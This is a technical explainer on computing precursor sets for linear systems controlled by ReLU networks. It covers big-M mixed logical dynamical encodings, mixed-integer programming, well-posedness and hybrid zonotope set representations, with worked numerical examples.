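# Mixed logical dynamical systems, precursor sets and ReLU networks: carrying hybrid-system reachability over through big-M encodings

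## What is a precursor set, and why compute one for a neural network controller?

A precursor set holds every state from which a system can enter a given target set in one time step. Control engineers compute such sets mainly for safety. For example, if the target set holds the positions in which two aircraft are too close together, its precursor set holds the states from which they could get too close in one step. Repeating the calculation on the precursor set gives the states from which they could do so in two steps, and so on. The calculation is well understood for systems with classical controllers. It becomes difficult when a neural network chooses the control action, because it is hard to find all the inputs for which a network produces a given output.

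### The neural feedback loop

A discrete-time system changes in discrete steps. Its state x lists the numbers that describe it at one moment, such as the position and velocity of a cart on a rail. Its input u is what the controller can choose, such as the push on the cart. An update rule x⁺ = f(x, u) gives the next state x⁺. The simplest useful rule is linear, x⁺ = Ax + Bu, with known matrices A and B. For the cart, with position p and velocity v, the rule might be p⁺ = p + v + 0.5u and v⁺ = v + u.

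A controller is a function π that computes the control input from the state. Here π is a feedforward network of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each hidden layer multiplies its incoming vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry. The last layer only multiplies and adds. Each hidden neuron is therefore either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. For a fixed choice of which neurons are on, the network is an affine function, that is, a matrix product plus a constant. The network as a whole is therefore piecewise affine, with at most 2^N pieces for N hidden neurons.

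With the network in charge of the input, the loop closes:

x⁺ = Ax + Bπ(x)

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) calls a closed-loop system with a neural network controller a neural feedback loop. Such a system is worth analysing after training because standard training procedures do not guarantee safety, and small changes in a network's input can produce unexpected output. Simulating many runs can reveal a failure, but it cannot show that none exists.

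### Successor and precursor sets

Reachability analysis replaces single runs with sets of states. The successor set of a set R, in the definition of Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, collects every state the system can occupy one step after leaving R, with inputs from an allowed set U:

Suc(R, U) = { f(x, u) : x ∈ R, u ∈ U }

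The precursor set starts from the other end. Given a target T and a domain X, the region of states under study, it is

Pre(T) = { x ∈ X : f(x, u) ∈ T for some u ∈ U }

This version leaves the input free: x belongs to the set if any allowed input would do. A network leaves no such freedom, since it assigns one input to each state, and the precursor set of the closed loop is

P(T) = { x ∈ X : Ax + Bπ(x) ∈ T }

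The names for these sets vary between papers. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) calls Pre(T) the backreachable set and P(T) the backprojection set. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) calls P(T) the one-step backward reachable set. As long as the network's outputs stay within U, P(T) is a subset of Pre(T), and often a much smaller one.

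The domain X excludes unrealistic earlier states that the target alone does not rule out. For example, Rober and colleagues point out that a vehicle at an absurdly high speed could reach the target from very far away. X must still contain every state the system might really have come from.

Applying P repeatedly gives the t-step precursor set Pₜ, the states from which the loop is in T exactly t steps later, with P₀ = T and Pₜ = P(Pₜ₋₁). If T is the unsafe region, any trajectory that is in it at step t must have started in Pₜ. So if none of the sets P₀, P₁, …, P_K contains a possible starting state, no trajectory enters the unsafe region within K steps, which certifies safety over that horizon. If the sets are exact, any overlap with the starting set contains a state from which the loop does reach the unsafe region within K steps.

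Forward analysis can certify the same thing by computing successor sets from the starting states and checking that none touches the unsafe region. Rober and colleagues argue for working backwards with the example of a robot that passes above or below an obstacle, depending on exactly where it starts. Many forward tools describe all possible futures with one convex set (a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points). That set has to span both routes, so it covers the obstacle and the tool can't certify safety. The backward sets grow from the obstacle and miss the starting region, so backward analysis can. A forward method that kept the two routes separate would also succeed, so the advantage comes more from the shape of the sets than from the direction of analysis. A stronger argument is that precursor sets depend on the unsafe region and not on the starting states. An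 engineer can therefore compute them once and then check the system's current state against them, as Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022) propose in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*.

Even so, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) find in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that backward analysis still gets far less attention than forward analysis, partly because the known techniques scale poorly. In classical systems, a change of variables turns backward analysis into forward analysis. This doesn't work for a ReLU network, because a neuron's output of 0 could have come from any input of 0 or less, and because the weight matrices often have no inverse.

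### A one-neuron loop worked by hand

Take a loop with a single state, a single neuron, and the domain [−4, 4]:

x⁺ = x − 1.5·ReLU(x − 1)

This is a neural feedback loop with A = B = 1 and π(x) = −1.5·ReLU(x − 1). The target is [0, 0.5].

If x ≤ 1, the neuron is off and x⁺ = x, so the next state lies in the target exactly when x does. This gives the piece [0, 0.5].

If x > 1, the neuron is on and x⁺ = x − 1.5(x − 1) = 1.5 − 0.5x. The requirement 0 ≤ 1.5 − 0.5x ≤ 0.5 is equivalent to 2 ≤ x ≤ 3, which gives the piece [2, 3].

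The precursor set is therefore [0, 0.5] together with [2, 3]. The target was one interval and the precursor set is two, with a gap between them from which the target is out of reach: x = 1.2, for instance, goes to 0.9. The map is not invertible, since 0.25 and 2.5 both lead to 0.25, and each patch of the network contributes its own set of solutions. With N neurons there may be up to 2^N patches, each with a convex piece of the precursor set or none. (Going back a second step changes nothing in this example. States up to 1 stay where they are, states above 1 land below 1, and so nothing ever enters [2, 3].)

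If the input were free to take any value in the network's output range over the domain, from −4.5 to 0, every state in [0, 4] could be sent into the target. Pre(T) would then be one interval of length 4, whereas P(T) has a total length of 1.5.

### Exact sets and approximations

Because exact sets can have so many pieces, most methods settle for a simpler set that errs on a known side. An over-approximation contains the exact precursor set and perhaps more. An under-approximation lies inside it and may leave some of it out. Which error is tolerable depends on the claim:

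| Set computed for the target | One-neuron example | If the starting set misses it | If the starting set lies inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0, 0.5] and [2, 3] | No start enters the target | Every start enters the target |
| Over-approximation | [0, 3] | No start enters the target | Nothing follows |
| Under-approximation | [2, 3] | Nothing follows | Every start enters the target |

So an over-approximation supports the claim that the system avoids an unsafe set, and an under-approximation the claim that it reaches a goal. Swapping them can make an unsafe state look safe. For example, someone who used the under-approximation [2, 3] to prove that the loop avoids [0, 0.5] would wrongly accept 0.3 as a safe starting state, even though it is already in the unsafe set and stays there.

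With disturbances, there are two exact sets. Akinwande and colleagues separate the states that *may* reach the target, under some disturbance, from the states that *must* reach it, under every disturbance. If the one-neuron update has an unknown error of up to 0.1 in either direction, the may-reach set grows to [−0.1, 0.6] and [1.8, 3.2], while the must-reach set shrinks to [0.1, 0.4] and [2.2, 2.8]. Avoiding a target requires the may-reach set or a set that contains it, while reaching a goal requires the must-reach set or a subset of it.

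The method of Rober and colleagues for linear systems yields the over-approximation [0, 3] here. It first ignores the network and encloses Pre(T) in a box, [0, 4]. Over that box it bounds the network between two affine functions. ReLU(x − 1) lies between x − 1 and 0.75x, so the next state lies between −0.125x and 1.5 − 0.5x. The method then finds the smallest and largest x for which this range still touches the target, which are 0 and 3. It never propagates a set backwards through the network. The over-approximation causes false alarms for some starting sets. For example, [1, 1.5] lies inside [0, 3], but the loop moves it to [0.75, 1] and it never reaches [0, 0.5]. Splitting the box at x = 1 removes the error, because the neuron is then always off on one part and always on on the other. The bounds become exact, and the method returns the two true pieces of Pre(T).

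Computing an under-approximation requires a further search. The procedure in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) starts from a box containing the precursor set and searches for the largest part of the box whose over-approximated successor set fits inside the target. For the one-neuron loop, an ideal search of this kind over single intervals would return [2, 3].

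False alarms also occur in less artificial cases. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the cart described above could enter an unsafe region within five steps when controlled by a network of 10 and 5 hidden neurons that had learned to imitate an optimisation-based controller. Their exact precursor sets did not overlap the starting set, which proves safety. The boxes from two earlier over-approximation algorithms by Rober, Everett and How did overlap it, so they could not prove safety. The comparison covered only one small system and left out the refined algorithm that Rober and colleagues had since published. It therefore shows that loose over-approximation can change the result of a safety check, but not how often this happens.

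### Mixed-integer linear programs

Exactness also has a drawback, because it usually requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP. A linear program minimises a linear function of real variables under linear equations and inequalities, and solvers handle very large ones quickly. A MILP also requires some of the variables to take whole-number values, here nearly always one of two values. A two-valued variable can record whether a neuron is on or off. Checking whether the one-neuron loop can get from [1, 1.5] into [0, 0.5] means solving a MILP with one such variable, which can be done by trying both values. With the neuron off, only x = 1 qualifies, and it stays at 1. With the neuron on, the next state is at least 0.75. Neither case reaches [0, 0.5], so the start is safe.

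With N two-valued variables there are 2^N cases, each an ordinary linear program. Solvers use branch and bound to avoid checking most of them. They first let the two-valued variables take any value in between and solve the resulting linear program. They then fix one variable at a time, and discard a whole family of cases when its linear program has no solution or cannot improve on the best answer found so far. On a bad instance, they can discard too few cases and the work grows exponentially with N. MILP is NP-hard, and no known algorithm avoids such growth on every instance. Solvers often do much better in practice. The largest MILP in the cart example has 85 two-valued variables, hence about 4 × 10²⁵ cases, but the commercial solver Gurobi took only 0.639 seconds to solve the MILPs for all five steps.

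This also explains why two papers seem to contradict each other. Rober and colleagues call the exact computation of P(T) intractable, even for linear systems. A year later, Zhang and colleagues gave a formula for it for linear systems with ReLU networks, and computed the five sets for the cart in 0.0452 seconds. The formula is quick because it stores the pieces of the set implicitly, in binary variables, instead of listing them. The hard computation comes later, when checking whether the set intersects another one. The number of variables in the description matters in practice because every later check includes them.

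### A method from another field, and its price

Control theorists had already been computing such sets for systems without neural networks. A hybrid system combines continuous change with switching, like a heater that turns on below a certain temperature. In *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021), Bird and colleagues gave a closed formula for the exact forward reachable sets of hybrid systems in mixed logical dynamical form, a standard way to write switching as linear inequalities with two-valued variables. Siefert, Bird and colleagues followed with precursor sets in 2022. A ReLU neuron is also a switch, and the well-known big-M formulation puts a ReLU network into mixed logical dynamical form, so the hybrid-system method should apply unchanged to neural feedback loops.

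Zhang and colleagues saw this and chose to build the set directly from the network. They remarked that the conversion adds auxiliary variables and produces a more complex set than their own formula. They did not say how many variables it adds or how much more complex the set becomes, so it is hard to judge the conversion. Its attraction is that it would let us apply the tools made for switching systems to loops with networks in them, including loops where the plant itself switches. How much complexity does the conversion add, and when is it still worthwhile?

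## How does a mixed logical dynamical model express switching as linear inequalities?

A mixed logical dynamical (MLD) model describes a switching system with one linear update rule and a list of linear inequalities, in which some of the variables can only be 0 or 1. Bemporad and Morari proposed it in *Control of systems integrating logic, dynamics, and constraints* (1999) for systems that combine physical laws, logic rules and operating limits. In a typical chemical plant, for example, the level in a tank obeys physical laws, a valve opens under an if-then rule, and a pump has a maximum flow. Most control theory at the time assumed smooth dynamics, so engineers usually controlled such plants with rules of thumb, as Morari explains in *Hybrid System Analysis and Control via Mixed Integer Optimization*.

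The new form was meant to turn questions about these systems into problems that existing optimisation software could solve. Bemporad and Morari used it for predictive control, where the controller solves a mixed-integer program at every step to choose its next input, and tested this in simulation on a gas supply system. In the same year, Bemporad, Ferrari-Trecate and colleagues (1999), in *Model Predictive Control*, formulated verification as a mixed-integer linear program over an MLD model. The form was therefore used for safety questions long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

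### The update rule and its inequalities

In the original notation, an MLD system has the form

x⁺ = Ax + B₁u + B₂δ + B₃z

E₂δ + E₃z ≤ E₁u + E₄x + E₅

The state x and the input u can have both real and two-valued entries, such as the level in a tank and whether a pump is running. The variables δ and z are auxiliary. Each entry of δ is 0 or 1 and usually records whether some condition holds, while the entries of z are real numbers and usually stand for products. (The full model also has an equation of the same shape for measured outputs, which reachability analysis can do without.)

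To advance the system by one step, we take the current x and u, find values of δ and z that satisfy the inequalities, and put them into the update rule. The inequalities can also include ordinary limits, such as the maximum flow of the pump. The update rule and the inequalities are linear, so the system's only nonlinearity comes from requiring δ to be 0 or 1.

More recent papers stack δ and z into one auxiliary vector w. *Hybrid zonotopes* uses this compact form:

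x⁺ = Ax + B_u u + B_w w + B_aff

E_x x + E_u u + E_w w ≤ E_aff

Herceg and Kvasnica explain in *Towards HYSDEL 3.0.alpha* that the notation changed because the old one sometimes separated binary from real variables and sometimes mixed them, and had no explicit place for a constant term in the update. The new notation describes the same model, with E_x = −E₄ and E_u = −E₁. A model's size is easy to read from the compact form as the number of real and binary entries in w and the number of rows in the inequality system.

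*Warm Start of Mixed-Integer Programs for Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Systems* (2019) also includes the auxiliary variables w in u, since an optimiser treats both alike. Keeping them separate is clearer for reachability, because a controller or operator chooses u, while x and u together normally determine w.

### Recording a condition in a binary variable

Suppose f is an affine function of the state and δ should be 1 exactly when f(x) ≥ 0. Let m and M be lower and upper bounds on f(x) over the domain.

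*Learning Mixed-Integer Convex Optimization Strategies for Robot Planning and Control* (2020) takes a constraint g(x) ≤ 0 that must hold when δ = 1 and writes it as g(x) ≤ M_g(1 − δ), where M_g is an upper bound on g. When δ = 1, the right-hand side is 0 and the constraint applies. When δ = 0, the inequality only requires g(x) ≤ M_g, which is always true. The rule works in one direction only, since g(x) ≤ 0 does not force δ = 1. It is called the big-M technique because the constant must be big enough that the inequality rules out no values of x when δ = 0.

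"Exactly when" needs both directions, and therefore two inequalities:

f(x) ≥ m(1 − δ)

f(x) ≤ (M + ε)δ − ε

Here ε is a small positive tolerance. If δ = 1, the inequalities become f(x) ≥ 0 and f(x) ≤ M, so the condition must hold. If δ = 0, they become f(x) ≥ m and f(x) ≤ −ε, so the condition must fail. Hence f(x) ≥ 0 forces δ = 1, and f(x) ≤ −ε forces δ = 0.

The tolerance is needed because an MLD model cannot contain strict inequalities, so it uses f(x) ≤ −ε in place of f(x) < 0, typically with ε equal to the machine precision. If f(x) lies strictly between −ε and 0, neither value of δ is feasible and the model has no next state. *Equivalence of hybrid dynamical models* (Heemels, De Schutter and Bemporad, 2001) treats this gap as irrelevant in numerical work, on the assumption that a computer with finitely many bits never produces such a value. That is reasonable for simulating single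 runs, but less so for computing exact sets of real numbers. A precursor set computed from this model would leave out every state in the gap and so slightly under-approximate the true set, which is the wrong kind of error for a safety proof.

Conditions can then be combined, because logical formulas over binary variables also become linear inequalities. "δ₁ or δ₂" is δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 1, and "δ₁ implies δ₂" is δ₁ ≤ δ₂. Setting δ₃ equal to "δ₁ and δ₂" takes three inequalities: δ₃ ≤ δ₁, δ₃ ≤ δ₂ and δ₃ ≥ δ₁ + δ₂ − 1. Any formula can be rewritten as a list of "or" clauses that must all hold, and Morari notes that each clause gives one inequality, with no further binary variables.

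### Replacing a product with a real variable

A binary variable selects a piece of the dynamics by multiplying it. The term δ·f(x) is f(x) when δ = 1 and vanishes when δ = 0. But a product of two variables is not linear, so an MLD model replaces it with a new real variable z and four inequalities:

z ≤ Mδ

z ≥ mδ

z ≤ f(x) − m(1 − δ)

z ≥ f(x) − M(1 − δ)

With δ = 0, the top pair becomes z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, so z = 0. The bottom pair becomes z ≤ f(x) − m and z ≥ f(x) − M, which both hold at z = 0 because f(x) lies between m and M. With δ = 1, the bottom pair becomes z ≤ f(x) and z ≥ f(x), so z = f(x), and the top pair only repeats the bounds. In both cases z must equal the product, and no tolerance is needed.

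Bemporad, in *Modeling and Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, gives a more general version for the instruction "if δ then z = f₁(x), else z = f₂(x)". It also takes four inequalities, which reduce to the four above when f₂ is zero.

### The standard example

The usual illustration, which goes back to Bemporad and Morari, has one state and one input:

x⁺ = 0.8x + u if x ≥ 0

x⁺ = −0.8x + u if x < 0

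with x in [−10, 10] and u in [−1, 1]. Let δ record whether x ≥ 0. Both cases then fit into one formula, x⁺ = 1.6δx − 0.8x + u, since δ = 1 gives 0.8x + u and δ = 0 gives −0.8x + u. Replacing the product δx with z makes the update linear:

x⁺ = 1.6z − 0.8x + u

The function f(x) is simply x, so m = −10 and M = 10. The condition contributes two inequalities and the product four. In the table they have the arrangement of the compact form, with all variables on the left:

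| Inequality | With δ = 0 | With δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −x + 10δ ≤ 10 | x ≥ −10 (always true) | x ≥ 0 |
| x − (10 + ε)δ ≤ −ε | x ≤ −ε | x ≤ 10 (always true) |
| z − 10δ ≤ 0 | z ≤ 0 | z ≤ 10 |
| −z − 10δ ≤ 0 | z ≥ 0 | z ≥ −10 |
| −x + z + 10δ ≤ 10 | z ≤ x + 10 | z ≤ x |
| x − z + 10δ ≤ 10 | z ≥ x − 10 | z ≥ x |

The model has one binary auxiliary variable, one real auxiliary variable and six inequalities. If x = 5 and u = 0, then δ = 0 would require 5 ≤ −ε, so δ must be 1. Then z = 5 and x⁺ = 8 − 4 = 4, which agrees with 0.8 × 5. If x = −5 instead, only δ = 0 is feasible, so z = 0 and x⁺ is again 4. Because both states have the same successor, the precursor set of a small target around 4 has a piece on each side of zero.

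The same system can also be written less compactly. Roll's *Control of Systems Integrating Logic, Dynamics, and Constraints*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives a general recipe for a system with s regions, each with its own linear update. Every region i gets a binary variable δᵢ, and the sum of all the δᵢ must be 1. One-way big-M inequalities ensure that δᵢ = 1 only if the state and input lie in region i. Every region also gets a vector zᵢ that equals δᵢ times its update, and the next state is the sum of these vectors. With n state variables, this makes s binary variables, sn real ones, and 4sn inequalities for the products alone. The example then needs two binary variables and two real ones, twice as many auxiliary variables as before, along with eight inequalities for the products, two for the regions, and the equation for the sum.

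### Well-posedness

An MLD model properly describes a deterministic system only if its inequalities allow just one outcome at each step. Heemels and colleagues call a model well-posed if x and u uniquely determine the next state and the output, and completely well-posed if they also uniquely determine δ and z. Usage varies somewhat. In *Model reduction of discrete time hybrid systems*, Vignali and Prandini call an MLD system well-defined only if its auxiliary values are unique. Models built with the rules above normally meet this requirement by construction. Bemporad and Morari supplied a numerical test for other models.

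When ε is 0, the model in the example is well-posed but not completely well-posed. The state x = 0 satisfies the inequalities with both δ = 0 and δ = 1, but the auxiliary variable z is 0 in both cases, so x⁺ = u either way. Setting ε to 0 also removes the gap just below zero and makes the model mathematically exact. For reachability, this exactness is worth losing a unique δ, since the sets contain states and it doesn't matter which value of δ produced them.

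It works because the two updates agree at the boundary, x = 0. Bemporad gives an example in which they disagree at the boundary: x⁺ = x + u if x ≤ 1, and x⁺ = 0 if x > 1. With ε = 0, the state x = 1 could go to either 1 + u or 0, so the model would no longer be well-posed. With a positive ε, the model is unambiguous but undefined for x between 1 and 1 + ε. For a safety proof, the ambiguity is preferable because it can only add states to a precursor set, whereas the gap removes some.

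*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020) avoids the problem by assuming that regions include their boundaries, overlap only there, and have updates that agree on any shared boundary. The pieces of a ReLU network always agree where they meet, because ReLU(z) has no jump at z = 0 and the network is therefore continuous.

### Why the domain must be bounded

All of these inequalities depend on m and M, which exist only if f(x) has finite bounds. If x could be any real number, x ≤ M would exclude some values however large M was. The modeller therefore has to choose a bounded domain of states and inputs first. The bounds of an affine function over a box are easy to find: set each variable to the end of its range that makes its term largest for M, or smallest for m. For example, if f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 and both variables lie in [−1, 1], then M = 4 and m = −2. Any upper bound keeps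 the model correct, as Morari notes, even if it is larger than the exact maximum, but a constant that is too small removes behaviour that the real system has.

Heemels and colleagues consider boundedness a mild condition because physical quantities usually have limits. However, it means the model covers only states within the chosen bounds. In the example, x = 12 violates the second inequality in the table for either value of δ, so the model has no successor for it. Runs that start inside [−10, 10] stay there, because the magnitude of the next state is at most 0.8 × 10 + 1 = 9. In other systems, a run can leave the domain, and the model does not describe what happens afterward.

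*Hybrid zonotopes* points out that when the domain is bounded, the auxiliary variables also lie in a bounded set W. In the example, W contains the pairs (δ, z) with δ equal to 0 or 1 and z in [−10, 10]. A set-based method can start from W and then cut it down with the inequalities.

### What HYSDEL automates

Writing the matrices by hand is tedious and error-prone, even for small systems. The journal article *HYSDEL* (2004) presents the Hybrid System Description Language (HYSDEL), which automates this step. The user declares the variables and describes the system using conditions, if-then-else rules, logic and linear updates. For the example, the user declares x as a real state with the range [−10, 10] and δ and z as auxiliary variables, then writes the condition, the product and the update. The compiler turns this description into the matrices of an MLD model, and can also produce a piecewise-affine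 version and a simulator for MATLAB.

The big-M constants come from the declared ranges, so the user still has to choose the domain. The original language also accepted only scalar variables, and users had to write out every equation line by line. Herceg and Kvasnica describe an extension with vectors, matrices and loops. Entering a neural network would require these, since each layer is a matrix equation with one switch per neuron.

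### Equivalence with other model classes

The MLD form would be of limited use here if it covered only systems that someone had designed as a mixture of physics and logic. Heemels and colleagues showed that it covers much more, by proving that five classes of discrete-time models can be converted into one another. Apart from MLD systems, the classes are:

- Piecewise-affine (PWA) systems, which divide the states and inputs into regions with flat sides and have a separate affine update for each region.
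- Linear complementarity (LC) systems, which contain pairs of non-negative variables, at least one of which must be zero in every pair.
- Extended linear complementarity (ELC) systems, which contain groups of inequalities, at least one of which must hold with equality in every group.
- Max-min-plus-scaling (MMPS) systems, whose formulas use only maximum, minimum, addition and multiplication by constants.

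Two models are equivalent if they produce identical trajectories from the same initial state and the same inputs, in the definition of Bemporad (2004), in *Efficient conversion of mixed logical dynamical systems into an equivalent piecewise affine form*. Some of the conversions have conditions attached:

| Conversion | Condition |
|---|---|
| PWA to MLD | The PWA system is well-posed, and its states and inputs are bounded. If it has jumps, the conversion is exact only up to ε. |
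| MLD to PWA | The MLD system is completely well-posed. |
| LC to MLD | The paired variables are bounded. |
| ELC to MLD | The gap between the two sides of each inequality is bounded. |
| MLD to LC or ELC | None |
| MMPS to ELC, and back | None |

On a bounded domain, a ReLU network can be converted to an MLD system in two ways. First, the network is piecewise affine and continuous, so the PWA conversion applies with ε = 0. Second, the network is already an MMPS formula, because each ReLU is a maximum and the rest is addition and multiplication by constants. Every neuron has a bounded input, so this formula can be converted to MLD form through ELC. The loop x⁺ = Ax + Bπ(x) adds only further linear terms.

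Heemels and colleagues rewrite the standard example this way, as x⁺ = −0.8x + 1.6·max(0, x) + u. The auxiliary variable z in the MLD model is therefore ReLU(x), so this textbook hybrid system contains a single ReLU neuron.

Earlier work had also included a controller in the model. In *On hybrid systems and closed-loop MPC systems*, Bemporad, Heemels and De Schutter proved that the closed loop of a linear or hybrid plant and a model predictive controller also belongs to all five classes when the controller uses a linear model, linear constraints and a quadratic cost. They wanted to apply existing stability and safety analysis tools to such loops, and networks are converted for the same reason. Later work combines a switching plant and its controller directly. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* describes the closed loop by joining the big-M inequalities of a PWA plant to those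 of any controller that has a mixed-integer form. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Piecewise Affine Systems with Stability and Safety* (2023) derives such a form for ReLU networks layer by layer.

The equivalence proofs show that a conversion exists, but the converted model can be larger than necessary. The standard example needs only one complementarity pair as an LC system, yet Heemels and colleagues count nine when they convert its MLD version by following their own proof. The choice of conversion matters even more for networks. The network in the cart example had 15 hidden neurons, so it could have up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 affine pieces. The general method for PWA systems uses one binary variable per piece, while an encoding that follows the max operations uses one per neuron, or 15 in total. Ordinary PWA systems can also be encoded with fewer binary variables. Vignali and Prandini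 study a system in which three thresholds create eight regions, and three binary variables are enough to distinguish them.

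## What is a hybrid zonotope, and how does it store a set made of many pieces?

A hybrid zonotope describes a set with a linear formula in hidden variables, some of which range over an interval while others take only two values. The two-valued variables let one formula cover many separate pieces, which precursor sets often have. A list of linear inequalities in x cannot do this, because it always describes a convex set. The hybrid zonotope extends two older forms, the zonotope and the constrained zonotope.

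### Zonotopes

The interval [2, 3] contains exactly the numbers 2.5 + 0.5ξ with ξ between −1 and 1. Here 2.5 is the centre, ξ is a factor and 0.5 is the generator of that factor. A zonotope extends this to n dimensions and any number of factors:

Z = { Gξ + c : every entry of ξ lies in [−1, 1] }

The vector c is the centre, and each column of the matrix G is the generator of one factor. For example, the centre (0, 0) and the generators (1, 0) and (1, 2) give the parallelogram with corners (2, 2), (0, 2), (−2, −2) and (0, −2). Each further generator sweeps the shape along a line segment, which usually adds faces, so a short formula can describe a complicated shape. In *zonoLAB*, Koeln, Bird and colleagues (2023) plotted a random three-dimensional zonotope with 200 generators and 39,800 faces.

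Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, since replacing ξ by −ξ reflects each point through c. So a triangle is not a zonotope, and neither is a parallelogram with one corner cut off. This seriously limits the use of zonotopes in reachability, where every switching condition and every target edge can cut a set in two.

### Constrained zonotopes

Scott, Raimondo and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained zonotopes*, removed the limitation by adding linear equations that the factors must satisfy:

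Z = { Gξ + c : every entry of ξ lies in [−1, 1], Aξ = b }

An example from Raghuraman and Koeln (2020), in *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes*, shows how an equation can make a cut. Take the parallelogram above and keep only the half-space 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3, that is, the points on one side of a straight line. In terms of the factors, 3x₁ + x₂ equals 3ξ₁ + 5ξ₂, which ranges from −8 to 8 over the parallelogram. The part to keep has values from −8 to 3. A new factor ξ₃ can record the position within this range:

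3ξ₁ + 5ξ₂ + 5.5ξ₃ = −2.5

When ξ₃ = −1, the left-hand side of the inequality is 3, so the point lies on the cutting line. When ξ₃ = 1, the left-hand side is −8 and the point is at the far corner. Values of 3x₁ + x₂ above 3 would need ξ₃ below −1, so the equation excludes them. The generator of ξ₃ is zero because this factor enforces the cut without moving the point. The operation adds one generator and one equation.

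Scott and colleagues used the same idea to prove that constrained zonotopes are exactly the convex polytopes, the bounded sets with flat sides. They enclose a polytope in a box, which is a zonotope with n generators, and then cut the box once for each face. A polytope with h faces therefore becomes a constrained zonotope with n + h generators and h equations.

Although this form resembles the original list of inequalities, it makes linear maps easier to apply because it restricts ξ and leaves x free. We only multiply G and c by a matrix, and the equations stay the same. With inequalities in x, a map that drops a coordinate can produce exponentially many new inequalities. Storing the corners of the polytope makes linear maps easy but intersections hard, and converting between corners and inequalities can take exponential time. Scott and colleagues put the practical limit for these older forms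 at about five dimensions.

### Adding binary factors

Now let one factor take only the values −1 and 1. The formula

x = 0.25ξᶜ + 0.75ξᵇ, with ξᶜ in [−1, 1] and ξᵇ equal to −1 or 1

has centre 0, continuous generator 0.25 and binary generator 0.75. If ξᵇ = 1, x runs from 0.5 to 1. If ξᵇ = −1, it runs from −1 to −0.5. The formula therefore describes [−1, −0.5] together with [0.5, 1]. The binary generator moves the centre of the interval, and the continuous generator gives it its width.

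The general definition in *Hybrid zonotopes* also lets the binary factors enter the equations:

Z = { Gᶜξᶜ + Gᵇξᵇ + c : every entry of ξᶜ lies in [−1, 1], every entry of ξᵇ is −1 or 1, Aᶜξᶜ + Aᵇξᵇ = b }

This is necessary for pieces that differ in shape. The precursor set of the one-neuron loop was [0, 0.5] together with [2, 3], and moving the centre of an interval cannot change its length. An equation can shorten one copy and leave the other alone:

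x = 1.5 + 0.5ξ₁ + ξᵇ, with ξ₁ + ξ₂ − 0.5ξᵇ = −0.5

If ξᵇ = 1, the equation becomes ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0. Then ξ₁ can take any value in [−1, 1], and x covers [2, 3]. If ξᵇ = −1, it becomes ξ₁ + ξ₂ = −1, which limits ξ₁ to [−1, 0], so x covers only [0, 0.5]. The table lists all six components for this set.

| Component | Role | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Gᶜ, continuous generators | Give each piece its extent | [0.5, 0] |
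| Gᵇ, binary generators | Move the centre from piece to piece | 1 |
| c, centre | Fixes the position of the whole set | 1.5 |
| Aᶜ, continuous constraint matrix | Ties the continuous factors together | [1, 1] |
| Aᵇ, binary constraint matrix | Changes the equations from piece to piece | −0.5 |
| b, constraint vector | Right-hand side of the equations | −0.5 |

The size of such a description is measured by its numbers of continuous generators (n_g), binary generators (n_b) and equations (n_c). *Moving Horizon Estimation of Hybrid Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2026) writes these as a triple (n_g, n_b, n_c), which is (2, 1, 1) for this set.

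### Counting the pieces

Fixing the binary factors ξᵇ gives a constrained zonotope with centre c + Gᵇξᵇ and constraint right-hand side b − Aᵇξᵇ. There are 2^n_b ways to fix them, so n_b binary generators describe up to 2^n_b convex pieces, or up to 1,024 pieces with ten generators.

The number can be smaller because pieces may overlap or their equations may have no solution. *Hybrid zonotopes* has an example with three continuous and three binary factors, whose only equation requires all six to add up to 1. If all three binary factors are −1, the continuous ones would have to add up to 4, but their sum is at most 3. That piece is empty, leaving seven non-empty pieces instead of eight.

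Conversely, any finite union of convex polytopes can be written as a hybrid zonotope. Bird's thesis, also called *Hybrid zonotopes*, gives a formula for the union of two sets. The formula adds one binary factor to select a set, along with continuous factors and equations that hold the other set's factors at fixed values. For the intervals [0, 0.5] and [2, 3], it gives a description of size (6, 1, 4), compared with (2, 1, 1) for the version above. A general-purpose construction can therefore produce a much larger description than necessary.

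The convex relaxation of a hybrid zonotope lets the binary factors take any value between −1 and 1. The result is a constrained zonotope that contains the original set. For the one-neuron set, the relaxation is [0, 3], which fills the gap between the pieces.

Some papers, such as *Motion Planning with Metric Temporal Logic Using Reachability Analysis and Hybrid Zonotopes* (2026), use factors that all run from 0 to 1. The first example then becomes x = −1 + 0.5ξᶜ + 1.5ξᵇ. The two conventions are equivalent, and switching between them doesn't change the three counts. The same substitution turns the 0-or-1 variables of an MLD model into binary factors.

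### Operations and their sizes

Reachability calculations combine sets through a few operations. In the table, Z and Y are hybrid zonotopes and R is a matrix with m rows. The last three columns list how much each operation adds to the description of Z, following the size rules in Bird's thesis.

| Operation | Result | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | All points Rz with z in Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
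| Cartesian product | All pairs (z, y) with z in Z and y in Y | Those of Y | Those of Y | Those of Y |
| Generalised intersection | All z in Z for which Rz lies in Y | Those of Y | Those of Y | Those of Y, plus m |
| Half-space intersection | All z in Z for which Rz satisfies one inequality | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A linear map with matrix R multiplies the generators and the centre by R. If R selects some of the coordinates, the map projects the set onto them, again without increasing the size of the representation. The Cartesian product places the matrices of both sets as separate blocks in larger matrices. Applying a linear map that adds z and y to the product of Z and Y gives their Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point z from Z and a point y from Y.

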